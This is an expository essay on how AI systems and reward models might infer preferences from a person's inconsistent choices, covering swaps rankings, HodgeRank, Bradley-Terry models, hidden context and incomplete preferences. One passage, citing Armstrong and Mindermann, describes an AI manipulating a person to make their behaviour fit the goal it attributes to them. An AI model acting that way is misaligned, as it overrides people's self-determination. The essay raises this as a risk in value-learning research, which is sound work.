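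Armstrong's later research agenda applies this idea to people by looking for preferences in their mental models, where they compare imagined situations. A choice would then be a mistake if it went against such a comparison. This seems closer to what people mean by a mistake than a statistical rule does. But we can read Alice's program only because its variables have meaningful names, such as one for the probability of winning. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would first have to work out what its parts represent.

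It is easier to ask people which of their choices were mistakes. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly indicate the same preferences, with rules for cases where they conflict. The nine evenings of regretted television would then count as mistakes because the person said so. But people's judgements of their own rationality aren't stable either. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave participants arguments about a well-known puzzle of rational choice, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. People also fail to notice some of their own biases. An AI that relied on their judgements would therefore have to resolve contradictions in those judgements as well as in their preferences.

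### Impulses and considered choices

Another approach is to assume that impulsive and considered choices come from different sources, and to trust only the considered ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model of this kind to study recommendation systems. In the model, a person decides deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they continue. The system is designed to maximise the time people spend, so it gives most weight to the behaviour that is the weakest evidence of what they want.

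In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose a calm song is worth 10 to them and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. If most other users want the singer, the system will play the singer by default. The listener can teach it otherwise by refusing a song, which means one turn with no reward. Over N turns, they get 10(N − 1) if they refuse once and 8N if they give in, so refusing is worthwhile only if they look more than 5 turns ahead. In general, the critical horizon is r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)), where r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. It becomes very long when the two values are close.

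A "not interested" button that takes a little effort to press shortens the critical horizon because it lets people state what they want separately from what they consume. The listener can press it and still play the singer's song about half the time. If the effort of pressing it subtracts 1, the first turn is worth about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 turns to 3.5.

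Shirali's results are theoretical and haven't been tested on real users. The model also assumes that people know how much each item is worth to them and that the system knows their strategies. The deliberate choice isn't always the one to trust, either. On a free evening, the same listener may want to hear the singer for hours, and an AI that dismissed this as an impulse would be wrong.

### People who are still learning what they want

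A person can also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before finding that they enjoy thrillers most. Neither slips from a fixed pattern nor a constant bias explains their early choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an AI can infer from watching such a person when it sees their choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

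Suppose first that we know only that the person's average regret per choice falls towards zero as they learn. The AI can then learn which option is best by guessing the one the person chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an AI that acted on this guess would lose at most 1 more in total than the person loses while learning.

An AI that sees only what someone chooses can't learn how they compare the options they don't choose. If someone watches only thrillers, they may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all genres equally. No method can distinguish these cases from the choices alone, so when thrillers aren't available, the AI can't tell what to suggest.

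An AI can learn more from someone who sometimes picks a worse option than from someone who always picks the best. If the person chooses in the Boltzmann way, picking better options more often as their estimates improve, the frequencies of their choices show how strong their preferences are. If the person chooses thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, the difference in utility is ln(2)/β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the AI's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option.

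These results are theoretical, with no experiments, and they assume that the person has a fixed preference to discover. If watching thrillers makes someone like them, their early choices weren't mistakes, and the AI would be wrong to discard those choices in favour of later ones.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Every model of human error will be partly wrong, so designers need to know how much harm small inaccuracies do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one about this.

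The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the one the AI infers. The squared error can exceed half of its largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions the AI saw. A real person is unlikely to be biased towards precisely those actions and not towards almost identical ones.

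The encouraging result excludes such cases by assuming a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding to them. If the condition holds, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the average error in the model of the person, where c measures how strongly the condition holds, so improving the model lowers this bound. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and they warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a disastrously wrong result without knowing it.

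They also tested the relationship in simulations and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an AI that assumed near-perfect play would be wrong about where they were trying to land. The AI's error shrank steadily as the researchers made its model of the player more like the real players. This is encouraging, but the AI had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers could check its answer against the true position. Nobody can check an AI's inference about what someone wants from life in this way.

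The size of the error depends on what the model leaves out. In simulations that included a driving task, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming random noise when the person had a systematic bias led to very poor inferences. An AI that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. Even an AI that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed only noise.

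Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in an AI's model of human behaviour are harmless. By one of their standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward function still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds when the error has the same effect on behaviour as a change to the rewards that preserves the order. For example, someone with β = 1 behaves exactly like someone with β = 2 whose rewards are all half as large. Halving every reward doesn't change the order, so an AI can misjudge how noisy a person's choices are and still rank the policies correctly.

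Unlike a wrong assumption about noise, a wrong assumption about short-sightedness can make an AI rank a person's preferences in the wrong order. Suppose someone counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value and chooses television, worth 3 now, over exercise, worth 5 tomorrow. An AI that assumes they count tomorrow in full will infer that exercise is worth less than 3 to them, and so rank it below television. Designers can therefore be vague about the amount of noise, but they need to get the main biases roughly right. Skalse and Abate later studied how large the errors become in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers wrong models together with the problem that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

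Mistaking a real want for an error can also lead an AI to interfere with the person. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if someone imperfectly pursues the goal the AI attributes to them, the AI can score higher by changing their behaviour, through manipulation if necessary. Their formal framework has no term for self-determination that would count against this. An assistant certain that the television evening was a mistake would have a reason to prevent another one, even if the person had simply wanted to watch television.

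## Finding the closest consistent ranking

An assistant can also look for the single ranking that fits the person's recorded choices with the fewest changes to them, and treat every choice that doesn't fit as an error. It doesn't have to decide beforehand which choices were mistakes or model the person's biases, but it does need a way to measure how far a ranking is from the record, and different measures can lead to different rankings.

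### Counting swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester count one swap for each option on the menu that a ranking places above the option the person chose. Each of these options would have to change places with the chosen one before the ranking could explain the choice. The total for a ranking P is

Σ f(A, a) · |{x in A : x P a}|

Here f(A, a) is the share of the record in which the person chose a from menu A, "x P a" means P ranks x above a, and the vertical bars mean the number of such options. The swaps preference is the ranking with the smallest total, and that total is the swaps index, which measures how contradictory the record is.

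We can check all six rankings of the three activities against the 20 evenings. The table gives the number of swaps, which we divide by 20 to get the total in the formula.

| Ranking | Exercise over reading (9 evenings) | Reading over television (9) | Reading from all three (1) | Television over exercise (1) | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, reading, television | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading, television, exercise | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
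| Reading, exercise, television | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Television, exercise, reading | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Exercise, television, reading | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Television, reading, exercise | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The swaps preference ranks exercise first, then reading, then television. It needs 2 swaps, which gives a swaps index of 2/20, or 0.1. The next best ranking needs 9 swaps. Apesteguia and Ballester treat a low index as a reason to trust the ranking. They treat a high index as a reason for caution, which could mean, for example, drawing conclusions only about options where the contradictions are mild.

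Picking the worst of ten dishes adds nine swaps and picking the second best adds one, but Houtman and Maks's index counts either choice as one discard. In the experiment with children and adults, participant 119 needed two discards and five swaps, while participant 60 needed three of each, so participant 119 was more consistent by discards and participant 60 by swaps. Such differences were rare, and the rank correlation between the two indices was 0.97 across the 58 participants who contradicted themselves.

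### How a few evenings can reverse the ranking

Suppose the person had chosen television over exercise on 8 evenings instead of 1. The ranking that starts with exercise would then need 9 swaps, the same number as the ranking reading, television, exercise. A ninth such evening would bring it to 10 swaps, so the other ranking would be the closest and exercise would move from first place to last.

We can see why by splitting each choice into comparisons between pairs, which doesn't change the number of swaps. Choosing reading from all three activities counts as choosing it once over exercise and once over television. In the original record, exercise then beats reading 9 to 1, reading beats television 10 to 0, and television beats exercise 1 to 0. These results form a cycle, with margins of 8, 10 and 1, so every ranking has to overturn at least one of them, and the swaps preference overturns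 the one with the smallest margin. Once television beats exercise by 9, the smallest margin is the 8 by which exercise beats reading. Overturning that result puts reading first and exercise last.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost every possible set of frequencies has a unique swaps preference, but a short record can still produce a tie or a near tie. The index is some warning of this, since at the tie it rises to 9/27, or about 0.33, more than three times its original value.

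The reversed ranking also shows that the order of two options can depend on a third. It places reading above exercise, although the person chose exercise on all nine evenings when those were the only two options. If the television broke and the assistant repeated the calculation without it, exercise would come first. An assistant using this method should therefore recalculate the ranking with only the available options.

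### Closest by another measure

Suppose someone rates the strength of their preferences in points, and prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 5, and C to A by 1. A rule that overturns the fewest total points gives the ranking A, B, C, which overturns only the 1-point preference for C over A. The ranking B, C, A would instead overturn the 2-point preference for A over B. This rule is known in voting theory as Kemeny's rule, and applying it to the margins in a person's choices gives the swaps preference.

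Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, measure closeness differently. Their method, HodgeRank, gives each option a score and makes the differences between the scores match the stated strengths as well as possible, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. When the person has compared every pair equally often, the best score for an option is its total margin over the others, divided by the number of options:

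- A: (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3
- B: (5 − 2)/3 = 1
- C: (1 − 5)/3 = −4/3

So B comes first, although the person prefers A to B. B's large lead over C raises its score, while A's small loss to C lowers A's score. Kemeny's rule counts only the comparisons a ranking overturns, whereas HodgeRank also penalizes a lead that has the right direction but the wrong size.

HodgeRank also splits the answers into a consistent part, which the scores explain, and a cyclic part, which no scores can explain.

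| Comparison | Stated strength | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | −2/3 | 8/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 7/3 | 8/3 |
| C over A | 1 | −5/3 | 8/3 |

If one set of scores explained all the answers, the differences around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would add up to zero. They add up to 8, and the least-squares solution spreads this evenly over the three comparisons, so each has a cyclic part of 8/3. The squares of the cyclic parts add up to 21.3 and the squares of the original differences add up to 30, so about 71% of the variation is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Here it suggests that an assistant should not rely heavily on either ranking (B, A, C or A, B, C). The same answers look much more consistent under Kemeny's rule, which overturns only 1 point out of 8.

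B's lead over A is weak in any case. Requiring A to score at least as high as B would raise the squared error only from 21.3 to 22. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the absolute errors instead of their squares, which makes the scores less sensitive to outliers. In this example, that method doesn't favour any ranking. The errors around the loop must still add up to 8, so the total absolute error can't be less than 8, and scores in any of the six orders can achieve that minimum, as can equal scores for all three options.

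The right measure depends on what the numbers mean. If they count how often the person chose each option, a small margin is weak evidence and overturning it seems reasonable. If they express how strongly the person feels, a method that ignores their size discards information the person gave. HodgeRank also gives the assistant scores, which it needs for decisions with uncertain results, while the swaps preference gives only an order. But scores calculated from counts reflect how often the person chose something, which may differ from how much they value it.

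For the 20 evenings, the two methods agree. HodgeRank can weight each pair by the number of times the person compared it, so the single evening when the person chose television over exercise has a tenth of the weight of the comparisons between exercise and reading. If we count each comparison as a win or a loss by 1 point, the scores put exercise first, then reading, then television, and explain about 62% of the weighted variation.

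In longer lists, the location of the cycles also matters. Jiang and colleagues give the example of asking many gourmets about hamburgers, hot dogs, pizzas, caviar, foie gras and truffles. Their answers may conflict within the first three foods and within the last three, while almost everyone prefers any of the last three to any of the first. HodgeRank can detect this pattern because it separates cycles among three options from longer ones. If most of the inconsistency comes from three-way cycles, the broad order may be reliable even though the order of close neighbours isn't. An assistant could then book a restaurant that serves truffles but still ask which dish to order.

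Longer cycles can occur without a three-way cycle only if the person hasn't compared every pair. For example, someone might compare six holidays only in neighbouring pairs, preferring each to the next and the last to the first. When a person has compared every pair and the strengths of their preferences add up to zero around every group of three, one set of scores explains all the answers.

Jiang and colleagues point out that even one person can produce the cyclic part by judging options on several criteria, as the buyer of Christmas ornaments did, so they don't assume that it is noise.

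### When the swaps preference is the true preference

Suppose a person has a true ranking P and sometimes chooses against it. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that P is a swaps preference if the record meets a condition they call P-monotonicity. Whenever P ranks x above y, the person must choose x at least as often as y across the menus that contain both, and more often if the record includes a menu of just x and y. If every possible menu also appears in the record, P is the only swaps preference.

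The proof starts from any ranking other than P, which must have two neighbouring options in the opposite order from P. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only for menus that contain both and from which the person chose one of the two. The person chose the option P ranks higher at least as often as the other, so the exchange can't increase the total number of swaps. Repeating this step eventually turns the ranking into P, so no ranking needs fewer swaps than P.

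Several kinds of error meet the condition. One is random noise added to each option's utility, as in the Boltzmann model. Another is an occasional lapse in which the person overlooks the best option and picks among the rest at random. A third arises when choosing carefully takes effort, so people accept some risk of a bad choice. An assistant doesn't need to know which kind explains the errors.

Discarding as few choices as possible doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose someone's true ranking is exercise, reading, television. On nine evenings with only reading and television on offer, they read on four and watch television on five. On ten evenings with all three on offer, they exercise on six, read on three and watch television on one. They choose reading over television seven times and television over reading six times, so the condition holds. The true ranking needs 10 swaps, and the ranking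 exercise, television, reading needs 11. But the true ranking requires 9 discards and the other only 8. Counting discards goes wrong because it ignores whether the person chose reading or television on the evenings when they passed over exercise.

The swaps method also doesn't inherently favor any ranking. If someone picked each of the three activities equally often from the full menu, every ranking would need the same number of swaps. Lu and Netzer (2023) prove a similar result in *The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* for shoppers, who can choose from infinitely many baskets. Instead of counting better options, they measure the volume of better baskets the shopper could have afforded. The recovery result still holds, but only under a stricter condition, which the data must meet in every choice situation and not just on average.

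That condition holds for a shopper who usually picks the best basket but occasionally picks any affordable one at random. A weaker sufficient condition covers some framing effects, if they cancel out across the different ways of presenting the choice. But the original condition fails for a more sensible shopper who always spends the whole budget and errs only in how they divide it. The swaps preference can then be distorted because it must fit errors concentrated among the baskets that use up the budget. Lu and Netzer suggest that treating the choice as how to divide the money may solve this problem. A general method can therefore depend on what the analyst knows about the errors.

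Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem, because the method assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Apesteguia and Ballester's main example is a person who chooses the best option they notice but doesn't notice every option. Suppose someone prefers exercise to reading but thinks of exercising on only one evening in five. They will read on 80% of evenings, and the swaps preference will put reading first, however many evenings are recorded. The same happens with the nine evenings of regretted television.

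A weighted version of the method can correct for this by giving each type of swap its own weight. Ranking exercise first counts the 80% of evenings spent reading as errors, while ranking reading first counts the 20% spent exercising as errors. Exercise comes first if an error of the first type has less than a quarter of the weight of one of the second. But the assistant can't learn these weights from the choices themselves, so its designers would have to know that the person tends to forget about exercise.

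### The repair inside reward models

Developers of chatbots make a similar repair when they train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. It gives each answer a score u and sets the probability that a person prefers a to b at

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. Scores can't form a cycle, so the trained model ranks the answers consistently even if people's comparisons were inconsistent.

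Suppose a rater compares three answers many times, each pair equally often. They prefer A to B in 60% of cases, B to C in 75%, and C to A in 55%. The margins are 20, 50 and 10 percentage points, in the same proportions as before. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by how often they won. A won 52.5% of its comparisons, B 57.5% and C 40%, so the model ranks them B, A, C. It predicts that the rater will prefer B to A about 53% of the time, although they preferred A in 60% of cases.

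The Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins. HodgeRank gives the same order when people have compared every pair equally often, which is why B comes first in both examples.

If the rater compares some pairs more often than others, the order can change even though the rater's preferences haven't. In this example, A overtakes B once the rater compares those two more than 1.5 times as often as each other pair, because the extra comparisons give more weight to the rater's preference for A over B. Developers who choose which pairs to show therefore influence which answer comes first.

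### What hidden differences do to the scores

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater was following. The paper proves that if people compare uniformly sampled pairs, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data ranks the options by Borda count, with the comparisons pooled over all hidden contexts.

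One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on feedback pooled from all users therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms the few who need the money.

Hidden context can cause the same problem with one person's choices. Suppose someone slightly prefers loud music on four evenings out of five but strongly prefers quiet music on the fifth, when they have a migraine. An assistant that doesn't know about the migraines sees them choose loud music 80% of the time and ranks it first. If loud music is worth 1 more than quiet music on an ordinary evening and 20 less during a migraine, its average advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, so an assistant that can't tell the evenings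 apart should choose quiet music.

The comparisons record which option a person preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its percentile among all the options in each context, averaged across contexts, so something unbearable and something mildly unpleasant can both rank at the bottom. Ignoring the strength of preferences isn't always a disadvantage, since a system that gave full weight to a few raters' most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport, because someone who wants one answer to win can help it by ranking its closest rival below answers they like less.

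If hidden differences act like random noise that affects every option in the same way, the model will usually rank the options by their average utility, as we would want. In other cases, it can get the order wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose a person prefers A to B in 60% of contexts, A to C in 55% and B to C in 90%, and the average utilities follow the order A, B, C. A is preferred to each of the others in most contexts, but the model puts B first because B is preferred 65% of the time on average across its two pairs, compared with 57.5% for A. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so replacing the Bradley-Terry model with a better way of fitting comparisons can't solve the problem in general. In the migraine example, the assistant would have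 to record the context or ask how strong the preference is.

Developers can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a range of possible scores, described for example by a mean and a variance. They calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's range. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both. A second version of the method gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, in the same order. Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined data, but their values differ so much that a single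 r² is hard to interpret without another to compare it with.

The ranges can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Scoring answers by the low end of their range reduced this to 13.4% in one version and 20.3% in the other. Both versions were about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness.

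Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the hidden repair also occurs in Direct Preference Optimization, a more recent method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry model, with scores implicit in the chatbot's own probabilities.

Rawat contrasts this with methods that treat the comparisons as a game, such as Nash learning from human feedback, and considers the game-based methods better suited to cyclic preferences. They look for a way of choosing answers, possibly at random, that on average wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. For the rater who preferred A to B in 60% of cases, B to C in 75% and C to A in 55%, the solution is to give A with probability 5/8, B with probability 1/8 and C with probability 1/4. B, which the reward model ranks first, is the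 least likely answer. An assistant that followed this solution would have no single ranking to act on, and would give the same person different answers to the same question. Rawat cautions that some of the links between these methods and voting theory come from preprints and aren't yet settled practice.

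## Keeping conflicts and gaps in the model

A swaps preference and a trained reward model both rank every option in a single order, which overturns some of the person's choices. An AI could instead use an approximation that keeps the conflicts and gaps in the person's preferences. The AI would then override the person less often, but it would sometimes have no best option to act on.

### Ranking only what choice never contradicts

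In 2009 the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Apesteguia and Ballester report that Green and Hojman independently arrived at the same ranking by treating a person as a list of conflicting selves. The rule can also handle framing effects, because it leaves two options unranked if the person's choice between them depends on the wording.

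Both exercise and television were available on two of the 20 evenings. The person watched television on one and read on the other. Television ranks above exercise because they never exercised when they could watch television. Reading ranks above television because they never watched television when they could read. Exercise and reading stay unranked against each other because the person chose each at least once when the other was available.

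An AI can act on this ranking by taking any option that no other available option ranks above. When all three activities are on offer, the AI would take reading, whereas under the swaps preference it would take exercise. When only exercise and reading are on offer, it may take either, although the person exercised on all nine such evenings. Bernheim and Rangel showed that the ranking contains no cycles if the record covers every possible menu, as these 20 evenings do, so the AI always has an option it can take.

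Nishimura's transitive core (2014) starts from preferences that may contain cycles. It ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y in comparisons with every option z. If y is at least as good as z, x must be too, and if z is at least as good as x, z must also be at least as good as y. Suppose a person sometimes chooses reading over exercise and sometimes exercise over reading, but always chooses reading over television and television over exercise. If we count an option as at least as good as another when the person has ever chosen it over the other, reading and exercise are equally good. Reading still ranks above exercise, because reading also beats television and exercise doesn't. Reading doesn't rank above television, because exercise is at least as good as reading but not as good as television.

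| | Swaps preference | Bernheim and Rangel | Transitive core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise or reading | Exercise | Unranked | Reading |
| Reading or television | Reading | Reading | Unranked |
| Exercise or television | Exercise | Television | Unranked |
| AI's pick from all three | Exercise | Reading | Reading or television |

The core also depends on how we read the record. If "at least as good" means "chosen at least as often", the choices from the 20 evenings form a cycle and the core doesn't rank any of the options.

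Apesteguia and Ballester object that both rankings ignore how often the person made each choice. The single evening of choosing television over exercise counts as much as the nine evenings of choosing exercise over reading. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking also compares two options using only the menus that contain both, so the 18 evenings that favour the order exercise, reading, television don't affect how it compares exercise with television.

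A defender of the cautious ranking can answer that the person never exercised when television was available. The swaps preference puts exercise above television only because of a chain of comparisons through reading. This chain is evidence for that order only if the person has a single ranking, which is the point in dispute. The cautious ranking also never treats a recorded choice as a mistake, since nothing on a menu can rank above the option the person took from it. That is an advantage if we don't trust an AI to identify mistakes, but it doesn't help a person who regretted watching television every time.

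More data could bring the two methods together, since nine evenings of television over exercise would make the swaps preference put reading first too.

But more data can also leave the cautious ranking almost empty, because a single mistake is enough to leave a pair unranked. If someone picks the worse of two options by mistake 5% of the time, the chance that they have never done so is 36% after 20 choices and 0.6% after 100. We could relax the rule and rank x above y if the person chose y at most one time in ten when x was available. On the 20 evenings, this would place exercise above reading and bring back the cycle.

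### Several utility functions at once

A person's choices may conflict because they have several goals. An AI can keep a separate utility function for each goal and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under every function. If outcomes are uncertain, the AI compares the options' average utilities under each function.

Suppose exercise scores 10 for health and 0 for rest, television scores 0 and 10, and a walk scores 4 on both. None of them beats another on both counts, so all three remain acceptable. A stricter rule that keeps only the options that come first on at least one function would exclude the walk, and an AI using it would never suggest such a compromise.

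The more functions the AI keeps, the fewer pairs it can rank. If the functions were unrelated, two would agree on half of all pairs, three on a quarter, and ten on about 0.2%.

*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) shows how an AI could learn such functions. In its example, a buyer, Alice, looks at a set of laptops and keeps as many as she likes. If she rejects one, she prefers at least one of the others, but she doesn't have to say which. If she keeps two, she finds them incomparable. This may be because she wants both speed and low weight, or because she doesn't know yet whether she will use the laptop for simulations or office work. The method treats these cases alike, although an AI could resolve the second by waiting to see what Alice needs.

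The method fits each utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its uncertainty at every point. It adds functions one at a time until its predictions of choices left out of the training data stop improving. One test used two utility functions to simulate choices from 50 menus of three options. The model's score, where higher is better, was −882 with one function, −34 with two and −42 with three, so the method correctly chose two. Larger menus made the functions harder to learn, because a rejected option could be worse than any of several others.

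The researchers also built choices from five datasets of measurements by treating three properties as utilities. For 3D-printed parts, these were roughness, strength and elongation. Their model correctly predicted 88 to 93% of the choices left out of its training. Models that require a winner in every pair reached 73 to 84% when a coin toss settled the conflicts, and 80 to 93% when the option that was better on two of the three properties won. One of these models did better than theirs on one dataset, by 93% to 91%. Some of the gap in the coin-toss version may exist because no model can predict a coin toss. The bigger limitation is that no human made any of these choices, so the results don't show that people's conflicts have this structure.

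### What happens when people have to pick

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* backs its warning about forced choices with a proof.

Suppose a rater finds answer x more helpful than answer y by 3 points but less safe by 2, and has no fixed view of how much each quality matters. In the paper's model, she settles the conflict by giving helpfulness a weight w and safety a weight 1 − w, and she draws a new w every time. The weights have an average of t and a variance of about t(1 − t)/s, so they vary less when s is large. If d₁ and d₂ are x's leads on the two qualities, the probability that she chooses x is approximately

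Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d₁ = 3, d₂ = −2, t = 0.5 and s = 25, the rater chooses x about 84% of the time. An AI that assumes one utility function plus random noise would conclude that she makes a mistake on about one comparison in six. If x were better on both counts, with d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 2, she would choose it almost every time.

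This is the formula for a standard model of random error, except that the noise varies by pair and is largest when the two qualities conflict. In principle, developers could use this difference to tell a torn rater from a careless one, because a careless rater would also contradict herself on pairs where one answer is better in every way.

The proof depends on the weights varying at random. Someone who always picked the safer answer when torn would look consistent, and the AI would learn a firm preference that they may not have. This mistake would be harder to detect because nothing in the data would look wrong.

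The paper also shows that misreading conflict as error can affect whether an AI defers to the person, and that letting people say when they can't compare two options removes this problem if they are otherwise rational. But someone may decline to choose because two options are too close to tell apart. The paper models this differently, with a single utility function and a smallest difference the person can notice. The refusals alone wouldn't show which model applies.

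### Being led in steps to a worse outcome

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that someone can lead an agent that has them, one acceptable step at a time, to an outcome it considers worse than where it started. For example, the traveller has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona, even if the Lisbon hotel becomes a few euros cheaper. Suppose an assistant has booked the Lisbon hotel at the lower price. It accepts an offer to swap that booking for Barcelona, then another to swap Barcelona for the Lisbon hotel at the higher price. Neither swap went against a preference, but the traveller is back in Lisbon and paying more.

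This is weaker than the stamp collector's money pump, because she wants to make each swap, whereas the traveller's preferences only allow the swaps. An assistant that knows both offers are coming can also avoid the loss by comparing the final outcomes, since the more expensive Lisbon hotel is worse than the cheaper one.

If the offers come as a surprise, the assistant can follow a rule of never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It may still swap the cheaper Lisbon hotel for Barcelona, but it will then refuse the more expensive Lisbon hotel. The rule fits a property called path independence, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses as a minimal test of rationality. Choosing from all the options at once must give the same result as narrowing down some of them first, then choosing from what is left together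 with the rest. An agent with several utility functions passes this test as long as it keeps every option that nothing beats. The traveller's assistant would keep the cheaper Lisbon hotel and Barcelona, and reject the more expensive hotel when it appeared. It risks ending up with the more expensive hotel only because booking Barcelona means losing the cheaper one, so it has to remember what it gave up.

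The drawback is that the assistant's choices depend on its history. Two travellers with the same preferences and the same Barcelona booking could get different answers about the more expensive Lisbon hotel, because only one of them previously had the cheaper Lisbon hotel. A critic could add that the assistant has filled the gap after all, since it now behaves as if it preferred Barcelona to the more expensive hotel. But it has done so for only one trip, and both cities are open again for the next. The objection therefore seems to be a reason for an assistant to record the options it has turned down, but a weak reason for it to invent preferences the person doesn't have.

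### Modelling the cycle itself

Sets of utility functions can represent gaps, but they can't represent someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If every function placed A above B and B above C, every function would also place A above C. To represent a cycle, a model has to predict each comparison directly instead of calculating it from the two options' scores.

The simplest way is to train a model that reads two answers together and estimates the probability that the person prefers the first. But comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 predictions. The general preference model, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build on, avoids this by giving each answer a list of numbers, a vector v. The strength of the preference for answer i over answer j is

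s(i, j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

where W is a matrix that makes s(j, i) equal −s(i, j). The model turns s into a probability in the same way as the Bradley-Terry model does with a difference in scores.

If each answer is represented by two numbers, we can picture the answers as points on a circle, where each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three evenly spaced answers then form a cycle, and if W has its simplest form, each beats the next with a probability of about 70%.

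On the circle, this model can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. An answer beats only those in the half-turn ahead of it, and answers within a single half-turn can't form a cycle because each beats all those further ahead. Huang and colleagues prove that using more numbers per answer makes this pattern possible, but that for any fixed count of numbers, the model still fails for some cycle.

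Their solution is to add an ordinary score r to each answer:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

An answer with a high enough r beats every answer in the cycle, whatever the second part contributes. HodgeRank makes a similar split but ranks the options by the consistent part alone, whereas the hybrid model uses both parts to predict what people will choose.

### A policy that no alternative beats on average

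An AI with a cyclic model can use Nash learning, which looks for a policy, possibly a random one, that no alternative beats on average. To compare two policies, we draw an option from each and find the probability that the person prefers the first. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, define the solution as the policy π whose lowest win rate is as high as possible:

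max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

A policy that maximizes its lowest win rate against any policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each propose an option and the person picks the winner. The lowest win rate can't exceed one half, because every policy wins half its comparisons with itself. There is always a policy that reaches one half.

Suppose someone always chooses exercise over reading, reading over television, and television over exercise, as in rock-paper-scissors. An AI that always planned exercise would lose every comparison with one that always planned television, and the other two activities have the same weakness. Now suppose the AI plans exercise, reading and television with probabilities e, r and t, and count a tie as half a win. The alternatives do as follows against it:

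- Always exercise wins r + e/2.
- Always reading wins t + r/2.
- Always television wins e + t/2.

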